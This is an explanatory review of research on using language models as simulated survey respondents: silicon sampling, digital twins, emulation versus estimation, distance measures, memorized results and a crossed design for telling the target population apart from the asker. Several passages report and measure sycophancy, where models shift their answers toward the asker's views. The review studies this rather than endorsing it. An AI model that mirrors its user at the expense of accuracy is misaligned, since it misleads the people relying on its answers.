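# Do language models track the beliefs of a target population, or mirror the person asking?

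## What it means to ask a model to speak for a population

Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models, which are programs that produce text, to stand in for survey respondents. The researcher describes a group of people to the model and asks how that group would answer a question. The answers are useful only to the extent that they match what people in the group believe, and studies of how well they match have reached conflicting results.

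Suppose a campaign worker asks a model, "What do rural voters think of a carbon tax?" Rural voters are the target population, the group whose beliefs the worker wants the model to represent. The worker is the asker, the person who writes the prompt (the text given to the model) or who appears from the prompt to be writing it. The model replies that most rural voters oppose the tax because it would make fuel more expensive. That reply may follow the target population, in which case it would have been different if rural voters held other views. It may follow the asker, who perhaps mentioned working for a candidate who opposes the tax. Or it may follow the model's default views, the answers it tends to give when the prompt describes no population and no asker. The worker can't tell which from one reply, because all three can produce the same answer.

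A model mirrors the asker when its answer shifts toward the asker's own views or framing. Mirroring is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the asker at the expense of accuracy or independence. In *Position*, a review of attempts to simulate human research subjects, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who suggests a restaurant over a movie and ends with "right?". That user tends to get a different answer from one who suggests the movie.

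Models differ in how they respond to a user's position. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) studied the advice that models give on 220 contested questions. On public policy, three of six models adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. All six could argue either side at full strength when the prompt told them which side to take, so the differences did not come from a lack of ability. Models may respond differently when asked to describe rural voters rather than give advice. Still, the asker's views and the model's own leanings could each explain an answer to a political question.

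### How a model comes to have answers at all

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It computes p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the next piece given all the earlier ones. It produces text by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the end and repeating the step. Because the probabilities depend on the earlier text, "As a coal miner, I think the carbon tax is" and "As a climate activist, I think the carbon tax is" lead to different continuations.

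*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two phases in which developers train such a model. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum discussions. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of a quarrel between two farmers, it writes the second half. Marks and colleagues argue that predicting text well requires some model of the people in it. In their example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that David wants the job himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them wants and knows. A plausible next post in a forum thread about fuel prices likewise depends on what the people posting want and know. This dependence is the main reason to expect a base model to carry information about how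 different sorts of people talk and think.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that its responses earn better ratings from people or automated graders. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one character, the helpful Assistant, out of the many that the base model can produce. The commercial chatbots that a campaign worker would use have all gone through post-training. When one of them answers as a rural voter, it does so as the Assistant playing a voter, and its answers may still reflect some of the Assistant's traits.

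### Personas, simulated respondents and digital twins

A persona prompt specifies whom the model should answer as. It can be as short as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from Anthis and colleagues, or run to many pages. A model that uses such a prompt to answer survey questions as one member of a population is a simulated respondent, and a set of simulated respondents is a silicon sample.

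*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) separates a silicon sample into profiles and the answers given those profiles. Researchers can control the profiles. If they copy them from a good survey, the sample will have the right share of pensioners and churchgoers. The answers come from the model. Ten thousand of them measure the model's tendencies more precisely than a hundred do, but those tendencies remain just as far from real people's answers.

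Most persona prompts describe a type of person, such as a generic "rural voter". A digital twin is a simulated respondent that researchers build from data about one real individual to answer new questions as that individual would. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) note in *Synthetic Personalities* that researchers can combine twins into any segment they define, but cannot break a generic persona down into individuals.

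For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected data for building such twins from 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.42 hours each answering about 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The researchers left some of the answers out of the twins' prompts so they could test whether the twins predicted them. They also asked the same people the test questions again. People reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%, so a twin that scored much higher would match a person's earlier answers better than the person did.

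In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) instead had an AI interviewer conduct two-hour spoken interviews. To simulate a person, they simply put the whole transcript into the prompt with an instruction to imitate that person, as Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* explains. In another project, *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the prompt opens with "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and continues with that person's survey and interview answers.

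Hou and Wang report that in the November 2026 revision of the study by Park and colleagues, the model's accuracy on held-out items of the General Social Survey was 60.4% with demographic facts alone and 72.8% when it also had interviews and survey answers. The participants agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time. The extra data thus closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographics alone and the participants' own consistency. The campaign worker, who has only the phrase "rural voters", is at the low end of this range.

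### Emulation and estimation

There are two quite different ways to get a population's opinion out of a model, and Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave them the names that follow. Emulation means producing many individual answers in character and adding them up into a distribution. A prompt for it might read:

> Answer the next question as a voter from a rural county in Ohio. Do you favor or oppose a tax on carbon emissions? Give only the voter's reply.

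The researcher runs the prompt many times, ideally with varied profiles, and counts the replies. Grief-Albert and colleagues generated 100 free-text answers to each question and used a second language model to sort them into the survey's answer categories. A base model needs a different prompt because it only continues text rather than following instructions. For base models, Grief-Albert's team wrote the start of an interview transcript in which the participant has already said "I am a Democrat", and ended it just before the participant answers the survey question.

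Estimation means asking the model directly what share of a population gives each answer:

> Out of every 100 voters in rural Ohio, how many would strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose and strongly oppose a tax on carbon emissions? The four numbers must add up to 100.

In estimation, the model describes the group from outside rather than playing a member of it, much as a pollster might guess a result before the data came in. The campaign worker's original question was an estimation request without the numbers. In tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models did better at emulation and post-trained models generally did better at estimation, so a result for one method is weak evidence about the other.

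The outputs also differ. An estimate gives the share of people who choose each answer, but no individual's set of answers. Hou and Wang point out that accurate shares for one question do not show how a person's answers to different questions go together. For instance, they do not show whether the people who oppose a carbon tax also oppose wind farms.

### Two early results

The term "silicon sampling" comes from a 2022 preprint by a group of political scientists and computer scientists, published as a journal article the following year. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, worked with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. They started from a known problem: the people who write on the internet are a skewed sample of the public. Their remedy was to take the mix of people from a proper survey and only the behavior from the model. If B is a person's background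 and V a vote, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

where the sum runs over backgrounds, P(B) comes from the survey and P(V | B) from GPT-3. The method works to the extent that GPT-3 gets that conditional probability right.

To test it, they turned the answers of real participants in the American National Election Studies into short first-person backstories, with details such as race, age, gender, party, ideology and church attendance. Each backstory ended in an unfinished sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete it with either candidate's name. The averages came out close to the survey's:

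| Election and candidate | GPT-3 | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, Romney | 0.391 | 0.404 |
| 2016, Trump | 0.432 | 0.477 |
| 2020, Trump | 0.472 | 0.412 |

The tetrachoric correlation (a measure of association for two yes-or-no variables) between each person's simulated and reported votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 correlation could not have come from reports of how people voted that year.

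These numbers are strong, but the case is easy because the backstories included party and ideology, which nearly determine a presidential vote in the United States. The correlation was 0.99 or higher for strong partisans, but for pure independents, whose party affiliation doesn't help predict their vote, it was 0.31, 0.41 and, in 2020, 0.02. The match also depends on technical choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reanalyzed another part of the study, in which GPT-3 had to reproduce the associations among a dozen survey items, and got correlations with the human pattern from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the configuration. Argyle and colleagues limited their claim to groups and said that the method does not simulate specific individuals.

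A few months later a second group came at the matter from the other side and asked whose views a model gives when nobody has told it whom to represent. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Their score for a question is

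1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that always picks the next option down has W = 1 and scores 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" has W = 3 and scores 0.

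All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. For most models, the gap with the public was comparable to the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Post-training had changed the default views of OpenAI's models. The base model davinci scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with the very conservative and 0.72 with liberals. On most questions, text-davinci-003 also put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which no real group does.

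Santurkar and colleagues then named one of 22 target populations in the prompt and asked 500 especially contentious questions. They tried three wordings and counted whichever worked best on each question, which favored the models. Most models moved closer to the named group, but usually by a similar amount for all groups, so the groups they had represented badly at the start were still represented worse than the others.

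The two findings are compatible. Argyle and colleagues gave a base model up to ten facts about each person and asked about one choice that those facts largely predict. Santurkar and colleagues gave a single attribute and asked hundreds of questions on many topics, and the worst default matches they found came from post-trained models. Each paper nonetheless started its own literature. The first launched silicon sampling, which companies now sell as a service. The method accounts for 34% of the papers on language models and surveys in a 2025 tally cited in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). The second helped start what *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) calls a "skeptical counter-current", and later work such as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) extended its question beyond the United States.

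### What "modelling beliefs" means

Modeling a population's beliefs means giving answers that change correctly when the population changes. Matching one poll is weaker evidence of this than it looks. If a state is half rural and half urban, and 30% of rural voters and 60% of urban voters favor a carbon tax, then 45% of all voters favor it. A model that answers 45% for the state and for each group is exactly right about the state but wrong about both groups. Hou and Wang describe the general problem, which is that errors can offset each other in a population average while distorting the differences between subgroups.

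The change also has to be the right size. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes 14,000 simulated respondents, each built from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. Those attributes accounted for about 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. Both models tested responded to them far too strongly. The variation that the attributes accounted for in the simulated answers was equal to 62% of the total human variation with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

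A model does not need to understand a population to speak for it. Santurkar and colleagues use "LM opinions" for brevity and say that they do not take models to have opinions of their own. Suchecki and Florès likewise call their interpretation behavioral. A model might get rural voters right because its training text contained polls of them, because it imitates how they write, or through some process with no human counterpart. The mechanism matters when the question is new. Anthis and colleagues warn that simulations can match people on the surface while working quite differently from them, and that accuracy on familiar surveys may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. For example, a campaign that has just drafted a carbon tax plan has no poll on it to check the model's answers against, and usually consults the model for that reason.

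## How to test whether a model follows the population or the asker

A researcher can test whether a model follows the target population, the asker or its own default views by changing the population and the asker separately and comparing the model's answers with a survey of real people.

### The crossed design

The test needs a question from a good survey of real people, at least two target populations that answered it differently, and at least two askers with opposing views. Every asker asks about every population, and nothing else in the prompt changes.

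Suppose the question is what share of a party's voters favor a carbon tax. In half of the prompts the asker mentions being a progressive, and in the other half a conservative. These invented figures are the model's answers and the survey's:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive asker | 85% | 45% |
| Conservative asker | 75% | 25% |
| Survey | 80% | 30% |

The target effect is how much the answer changes when only the named population changes. It is 40 points with the progressive asker (85 − 45) and 50 with the conservative one (75 − 25), so 45 on average. The true gap between the parties is 50 points. The asker effect is how much the answer changes when only the asker changes. It is 10 points for Democrats (85 − 75) and 20 for Republicans (45 − 25), so 15 on average. It should be 0, because the share of Republicans who favor the tax does not depend on who asks.

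Three extreme cases help interpret such numbers. A perfect tracker gives every asker the survey's figures. A pure mirror ignores the population and gives each asker a figure that suits their side. A pure default gives every asker the same figure for every population.

| | Democrats, progressive asker | Democrats, conservative asker | Republicans, progressive asker | Republicans, conservative asker | Target effect | Asker effect |
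|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tracker | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Pure mirror | 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Pure default | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Model in the example | 85 | 75 | 45 | 25 | 45 | 15 |

The test needs all four combinations of asker and target. If progressives ask only about Democrats and conservatives only about Republicans, the pure mirror answers 80 and 30 and looks perfectly accurate. The model in the example answers 85 and 25, and its apparent target effect of 60 points is the target effect of 45 plus the asker effect of 15. Using only one asker also hides the asker effect. With only the conservative asker, the gap between the parties is exactly 50, the correct value, and the test can't reveal that a progressive would have got a different answer.

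The two effects don't measure whether the answers are accurate overall. Suppose true support is 80% among Democrats and 30% among Republicans, and a model answers 70% and 20%, whoever asks. Its target effect is 50 points and its asker effect is 0, yet every answer is 10 points too low. A full test therefore also reports the error for each combination of population and asker. Adding prompts that leave out the asker, the population or both helps too. The prompts with neither give the model's default views.

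How the prompt reveals the asker's views matters, because a model may react to a label ("I'm a conservative") but not to a stated opinion on the tax, or the reverse. An opinion can also be informative. If the asker reports that all the neighbors oppose the tax, a sensible forecaster might adjust the estimate a little. *BASIL* (2025) separates this adjustment from deference by attributing the same belief to a third party instead of the user.

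Chance also affects these figures. If each figure in the example came from 100 independent simulated respondents, the standard error of the asker effect would be about 4 points. An effect of 15 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, but one of 5 points could plausibly be due to chance. The survey also has sampling error. With 400 Republicans in the sample, a result of 30% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

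*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the published experiment closest to this design. Models commented on 450 short news items about policy. In one part, five models played a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character and were told the user's political label, a stated opinion, both or neither. Three other language models scored every reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The character accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in these scores, but for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's label or opinion moved the reply. A model playing a conservative thus answered from further to the right, but the user still shifted its replies about as much as when it played other characters. This suggests that naming a population in the prompt won't by itself remove the asker's influence. The experiment does not show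 whether the replies were accurate, because it did not compare the characters' opinions with a survey of the groups they represented.

### Measuring how far apart two sets of answers are

A single percentage is enough for a yes-or-no question. Most survey questions offer more options, and the researcher then needs a measure of how far the model's shares are from the survey's. Suppose that people and a model answer a question about the carbon tax as follows:

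| | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Somewhat favor | Strongly favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Humans, running total | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Model, running total | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If pᵢ is the human share for option i and qᵢ the model's, then

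TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20.

A fifth of the model's answers would have to switch to another option to match the human ones. That fraction doesn't depend on how far apart the options are.

The Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues used in their score, does take account of how far. For options in a fixed order, one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals. With Pₖ and Qₖ for the human and model shares that fall on option k or lower,

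W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ| = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.40.

The average answer has to move 0.40 steps. The model puts 0.20 too much weight on "strongly favor". Of that, 0.05 must move back one step, 0.10 two steps and 0.05 three steps, for a total of 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.40.

A model might get the two middle options right but move 0.20 of the probability from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Its total variation distance is also 0.20, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.60 because each misplaced answer is three steps off. Total variation suits unordered options, such as a list of parties, while Wasserstein suits ordered scales. However, unit spacing assumes that the step from "somewhat oppose" to "somewhat favor" is the same size as the step from "somewhat favor" to "strongly favor".

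Both measures can be used in the crossed design. The distance between the answers a model gives about Republicans to a progressive and to a conservative measures the asker's effect on the whole distribution. Distance does not show direction, so the researcher must also check whether the answers moved toward the asker's views. Random variation alone produces some distance, so the researcher should compare this distance with the one between two batches of answers to the same asker.

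### Totals can match while the description does no work

A panel of simulated respondents can match a survey's totals even if the descriptions of the respondents contribute nothing. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested this with panels of up to 500 simulated respondents. Each prompt gave four facts about the respondent, such as gender, age band, region and education, and the respondents answered check-all-that-apply questions from American and German surveys. Across nine pairings of a model with a set of questions, the panels' percentages were off by 12.39 points on average. Doudkin then asked the same models to estimate the percentages directly, without describing any respondents. These estimates were off by 6.27 points on average and were more accurate than the panel's in all nine pairings.

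The panels' error fell to 5.34 points, lower than the plain question's, when the simulated respondents gave a probability for each option instead of picking options and Doudkin adjusted for limits on how many they could pick. But if a model can come close to the totals without any simulated respondents, a panel's match with the totals is no evidence that it simulates anyone.

Doudkin also tested groups with no published results. He used the raw data of an American survey to compute the answers of three narrow groups, each defined by all four characteristics at once. The better of the two panel methods had an average error of 7.65 points and the plain question 7.47, both slightly worse than the 7.00 from ignoring the group descriptions and repeating the national percentages for every group. In a follow-up on 30 more groups, when two models gave the probability of each option, their answers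 rose and fell from group to group roughly as the real ones did, with median correlations of 0.79 and 0.86, but the levels were off by about 4.5 points. These correlations are probably inflated, because Doudkin had chosen groups that differed widely. His company has a commercial interest in simulated panels, but these results count against the usual way of validating them.

The national figures, repeated for every group, are therefore a useful baseline for any panel. If a model's estimates for the groups are no more accurate than this baseline, it has no usable target effect for those groups, even if it predicts the totals well.

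Some failures show up before anyone pays for a survey. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how much harm various claims could do to particular groups, answering as men, as women or as people on average. If the population consists of men and women, the average has to satisfy

average = q · (men's rating) + (1 − q) · (women's rating)

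for some q between 0 and 1. When men rate a claim at 2 out of 6 and women at 4, no mixture of them can produce an average of 5. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt wording met this requirement when the threshold was 80% of the claims. Neumann and colleagues also checked whether men and women differed on abortion, where they expected a gap, and agreed on claims like "A circle is round." None of the nine models got both right. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a large gap on abortion but also a gap of 0.45 points on the trivial claims, while GPT-4 produced almost no gap on either. Passing these checks would not make a model accurate, but a model that fails them is not worth the cost of a full test.

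### Agreement with individuals can rise while the distribution gets worse

Comparing each simulated respondent with the real person behind it measures how well the model predicts individuals, so it doesn't replace a comparison of totals, even if totals are weak evidence. Improving the individual predictions can also make the overall distribution of simulated answers less accurate.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey had answered two questions about vaccines. The models knew six facts about each person, including party. Six prompts varied where the party came in the description and whether the description read like casual prose or a formal survey record. Huang and Lee measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a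 statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With quadratic weights it equals

κ = 1 − (mean squared error) / (s² + t² + d²),

where s² and t² are the variances of the predictions and the real answers, and d is the difference between their averages. Anything that makes the denominator larger can raise κ without making the predictions any closer. Suppose the real answers have a variance of 0.6, the predictions have a variance of 0.2, the averages agree and the mean squared error is 0.50. Then κ is 1 − 0.50/0.80, or about 0.38. If a new prompt doubles the variance of the predictions and raises the error to 0.52, κ goes up to 0.48.

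On the question of how much confidence people had in federal oversight of vaccine safety, formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's κ by 0.046 on average, but its mean squared error also rose and its Wasserstein distance from the real answers grew by 0.036. That increase in distance is small compared with the starting value of 0.37. It is still a reason not to tune a prompt on one measure alone, especially since the formal style brought the other two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, closer to the real distribution.

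On the other question, whether vaccines are safe, the two measures disagreed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest κ of the three language models, 0.32. An ordered logit, an ordinary statistical model that Huang and Lee fitted to the same six facts, reached 0.34. Claude put people in roughly the right order, but it predicted that 34% of the participants would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

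A model can also fail in the opposite way, by matching the distribution of answers perfectly but assigning the answers to the wrong people. Which measure matters depends on the use. The campaign worker studying rural voters as a group needs an accurate distribution, while a company that uses digital twins to decide which customer gets which offer needs accurate predictions for each individual.

### The model may remember the results

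Most tests compare a model with surveys that were public before its developers trained it, so the model may be repeating figures it has seen. That is fine if the user only wants to know what past polls found, but it makes the test a poor guide to how the model will handle a new question. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, and only one tested predictions on new material.

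Asking a model to recite the published results does not show whether its answers rely on memory. The models in Doudkin's study declined to recite them, but they could still have started from a remembered figure and adjusted it. Questions newer than the model are a better test. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) uses 250 questions from polls that nine pollsters in nine countries conducted between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after developers had trained every model in the test. The models could not search the web for the answers. Forecasts of the November 2026 US elections also cannot rely on remembered results if the models made them before the count.

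New questions have produced mixed results. The one exception among the 53 studies has since appeared as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. In that study, GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated highly with the real effects even for experiments that weren't public by its training cutoff. Memory therefore can't explain all of its success. However, it consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

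Models have done worse at predicting the distribution of answers to new questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used preregistered tests to compare simulated and real answers to 22 candidate questions for the 2026 wave of a survey. Nine of the questions had never appeared in any form. The simulated and real distributions differed significantly for most questions. A change in public opinion since the previous wave probably doesn't explain this, because the 44 questions asked in both years had almost the same ranking by average answer (a rank correlation of 0.98). Significance tests can detect quite small differences, though, so this result is only weak evidence of how large the errors were.

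For *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) worked with Verasight, a polling firm that sells surveys of real people, to build a simulated respondent for each of 1,500 Americans in a June 2025 poll. On approval of President Trump, the best of the OpenAI models he tried was off by about 4 points per answer option. He then asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules, which had entered the debate after the model's training data ended. Support was 59% among the simulated respondents, compared with 28% in the poll. No simulated respondent answered "don't know", compared with 29% of real people. The gap in training data may not be the whole cause, because opinions on zoning also follow party lines far less closely than approval of a president does. A campaign with a newly drafted plan may well face both problems.

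### When simulated answers count as evidence about people

Researchers often show that a model matched people in one study and then use it in place of people in the next. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. They say two conditions from econometrics must hold before anyone substitutes a model's answers for human ones without adjustment.

One condition is that there is no training leakage, meaning that the model's training text doesn't contain the study's questions or others of the kind the researcher wants to generalize to. Researchers can meet this condition by using a model whose training text is public or by studying only material newer than the model. For the big commercial models, which tend to imitate people best, developers usually publish only a cutoff date. A researcher who only wants to know how accurate a model is can avoid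 the condition by listing every scenario of interest, drawing a random sample from the list and collecting human answers for the sample. The model's accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorized part of the list.

The other condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. Suppose a researcher wants the gap between two groups, with Z equal to 1 for members of one and 0 for the other, and ε is the model's error. Using the model's answers in an ordinary regression shifts the estimated gap by

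Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z),

which here is just the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. In the carbon-tax example, the model's answers averaged over both askers are 80% for Democrats, which is correct, and 35% for Republicans, which is 5 points too high. The shift is 0 − 5 = −5, so the researcher finds a gap of 45 points instead of 50. High accuracy offers little protection. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time and still biased an estimate by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

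To show that the errors are harmless, a researcher needs human answers to the same question, and anyone who has enough of those hardly needs the simulation. For confirmatory work, Hullman and colleagues therefore favor statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. One version of it estimates a population average as

human average − λ · (model's average for the people surveyed − model's average for everyone else simulated),

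where λ sets how much weight the model gets. Suppose that 35% of 200 rural voters in a survey favor the tax. The model predicts 45% for those same 200 people and 44% for 10,000 other rural profiles. With λ = 1, the estimate is 35 − (45 − 44) = 34%. The model's 10-point exaggeration appears in both of its averages and cancels out. What remains is its hint that the 200 people were slightly more favorable than rural voters in general.

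The cancellation works only if both sets of prompts have the same asker. In the crossed example, the model overstates Republican support by 15 points when the progressive asks and understates it by 5 when the conservative asks, so a correction learned with one asker would be 20 points off for the other.

So far the gains from calibration have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, or about 13%. Another study, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, found gains of up to 14%. For users with no survey, they discuss a more limited role, in which the model helps choose the most promising of many ideas to test on real people. The model's bias can still mislead users here. In a large set of replications, simulated participants produced significant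 results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model.

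## Asking for the distribution and asking for the person

A model can have accurate information about a population and still misrepresent that population when it answers in character. Suppose 60% of rural voters oppose a carbon tax and the model has accurate information about this. It answers 60% when a researcher asks what share of rural voters oppose the tax. But if the researcher asks it to reply as a rural voter, it may give the most typical reply, opposing the tax, on every run, so that a hundred simulated voters show 100% opposition.

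A model that always gives each group's most common answer also distorts comparisons between groups. If 40% of urban voters oppose the tax, the real gap between the groups is 20 points, but the model shows a gap of 100. If 80% of urban voters oppose it, the model puts both groups at 100%, and the real 20-point gap disappears.

### Three pairs of models

Grief-Albert and colleagues measured this difference by asking the same models the same questions both ways. They used 59 questions about economic opinion, each with four answer options, from a September 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. The target population was either the whole public or one of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. The researchers tested three pairs of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with each pair made up of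 a base model and its post-trained version. The models in one pair, from the Qwen3 family, each had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The other two pairs came from the Olmo 3 family, one with 7 billion parameters per model and the other with 32 billion.

For emulation, the models replied in free text without seeing the answer options. A language model then sorted the replies into those options, and it agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200. For estimation, the models saw the options and gave a percentage for each. The post-trained models were instructed to do this, while the base models completed a partial sentence stating the distribution.

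These are the average distances from the real answers across the seven target populations. The uniform guess gives every option the same share, so it uses no information about anyone.

| Model | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
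| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.267 | – | – |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation than their post-trained versions for every population and on both measures. The post-trained models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs. In the smallest pair, the two versions were about equal at estimation, and neither did better than the uniform guess.

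The gap is clearest in the largest post-trained model, which misplaced fewer than a fifth of the answers when it estimated the distribution but more than two fifths when it answered in character. Measured by total variation, all three post-trained models did worse in character than a guess that ignores the question. A lack of information can't explain this for the two larger models, at least, because their estimates of the distribution were much closer to the truth.

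The base models' advantage at emulation is modest. They beat the uniform guess on Wasserstein distance in 20 of 21 combinations of model and population, but on total variation distance in only 11. They often chose an option next to the right one. In the two larger pairs, the post-trained model's estimates were closer to the real answers than the base model's emulation. A researcher who only needs percentages therefore has little reason to use a base model of that size. Emulation with a base model makes more sense when the researcher needs the replies themselves, for instance to see the different ways people might phrase an objection.

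Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic that was tested only on estimation, had about half the error of the uniform guess. Its total variation distance was 0.119 for very liberal respondents, 65% below the uniform guess's, and 0.174 for very conservative respondents, only 26% below. The improvement was smaller for very conservative respondents partly because they spread their answers more evenly, which makes the uniform guess more accurate, but Claude's own error was also larger for them.

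Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the simulated groups differed from one another as the real ones do. For each of the 15 pairs among the six groups, they compared the distance between the simulated groups with the distance between the real ones. In the base models, the distances were about 70% of the human distances on average, and the ranking of pairs from most to least alike correlated with the human ranking at 0.61 to 0.75. In the post-trained models, the distances were about twice the human distances, and the correlations were weaker, at 0.35 to 0.59. Chance variation between batches of about 100 replies adds somewhat to the measured distances, so the base models may understate the real differences by more than these figures suggest.

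*When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four post-trained models on American and international surveys and found gaps between groups two to four times the human size. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest. Uniform replies are a likely cause. In the Pew experiment, the post-trained models' replies shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as the base models' did, even though the researchers had raised the temperature, which makes output more varied. Grief-Albert and colleagues suspect that the replies lose variety because the Assistant is playing the voter.

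The experiment covers one topic in one country. Its survey dates from 2019 and the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so changes in opinion may account for some of the error. The two kinds of model also needed different prompts, which may have affected the comparison. As a check, the researchers replaced the free-text replies with the probabilities that Qwen3 models of several sizes gave to the option letters. The base models did better at every size. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the test with the strongest commercial models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

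### Does the gap hold for other surveys and newer models?

On political issues, models also match a group's answers more closely when asked to estimate their distribution than when asked to answer as a member of the group. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which made 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer 20 times as a member of the group, and separately to estimate the distribution of the group's answers.

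The stated distribution was closer to the real one than the in-character answers were in 77% of the combinations. It was also closer to the group's average answer in 73%, so its advantage went beyond a better spread. In character, the model often chose the same option all 20 times. That helped only in some cases where the real group was nearly unanimous, because the stated distributions were too spread out in those cases.

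Gong and colleagues also found that the size of an estimate's error was partly predictable, which helps anyone deciding whether to trust the estimate. A regression using only the group and the wording of the question explained about half of the variation in error size on questions not used to fit it. For example, estimates were worse for conservatives and apparently better for questions on abortion. The same approach failed to predict errors in the answers given in character. The study tested only one model, and the survey data was published before that model's training cutoff, so memorized results may have improved the estimates.

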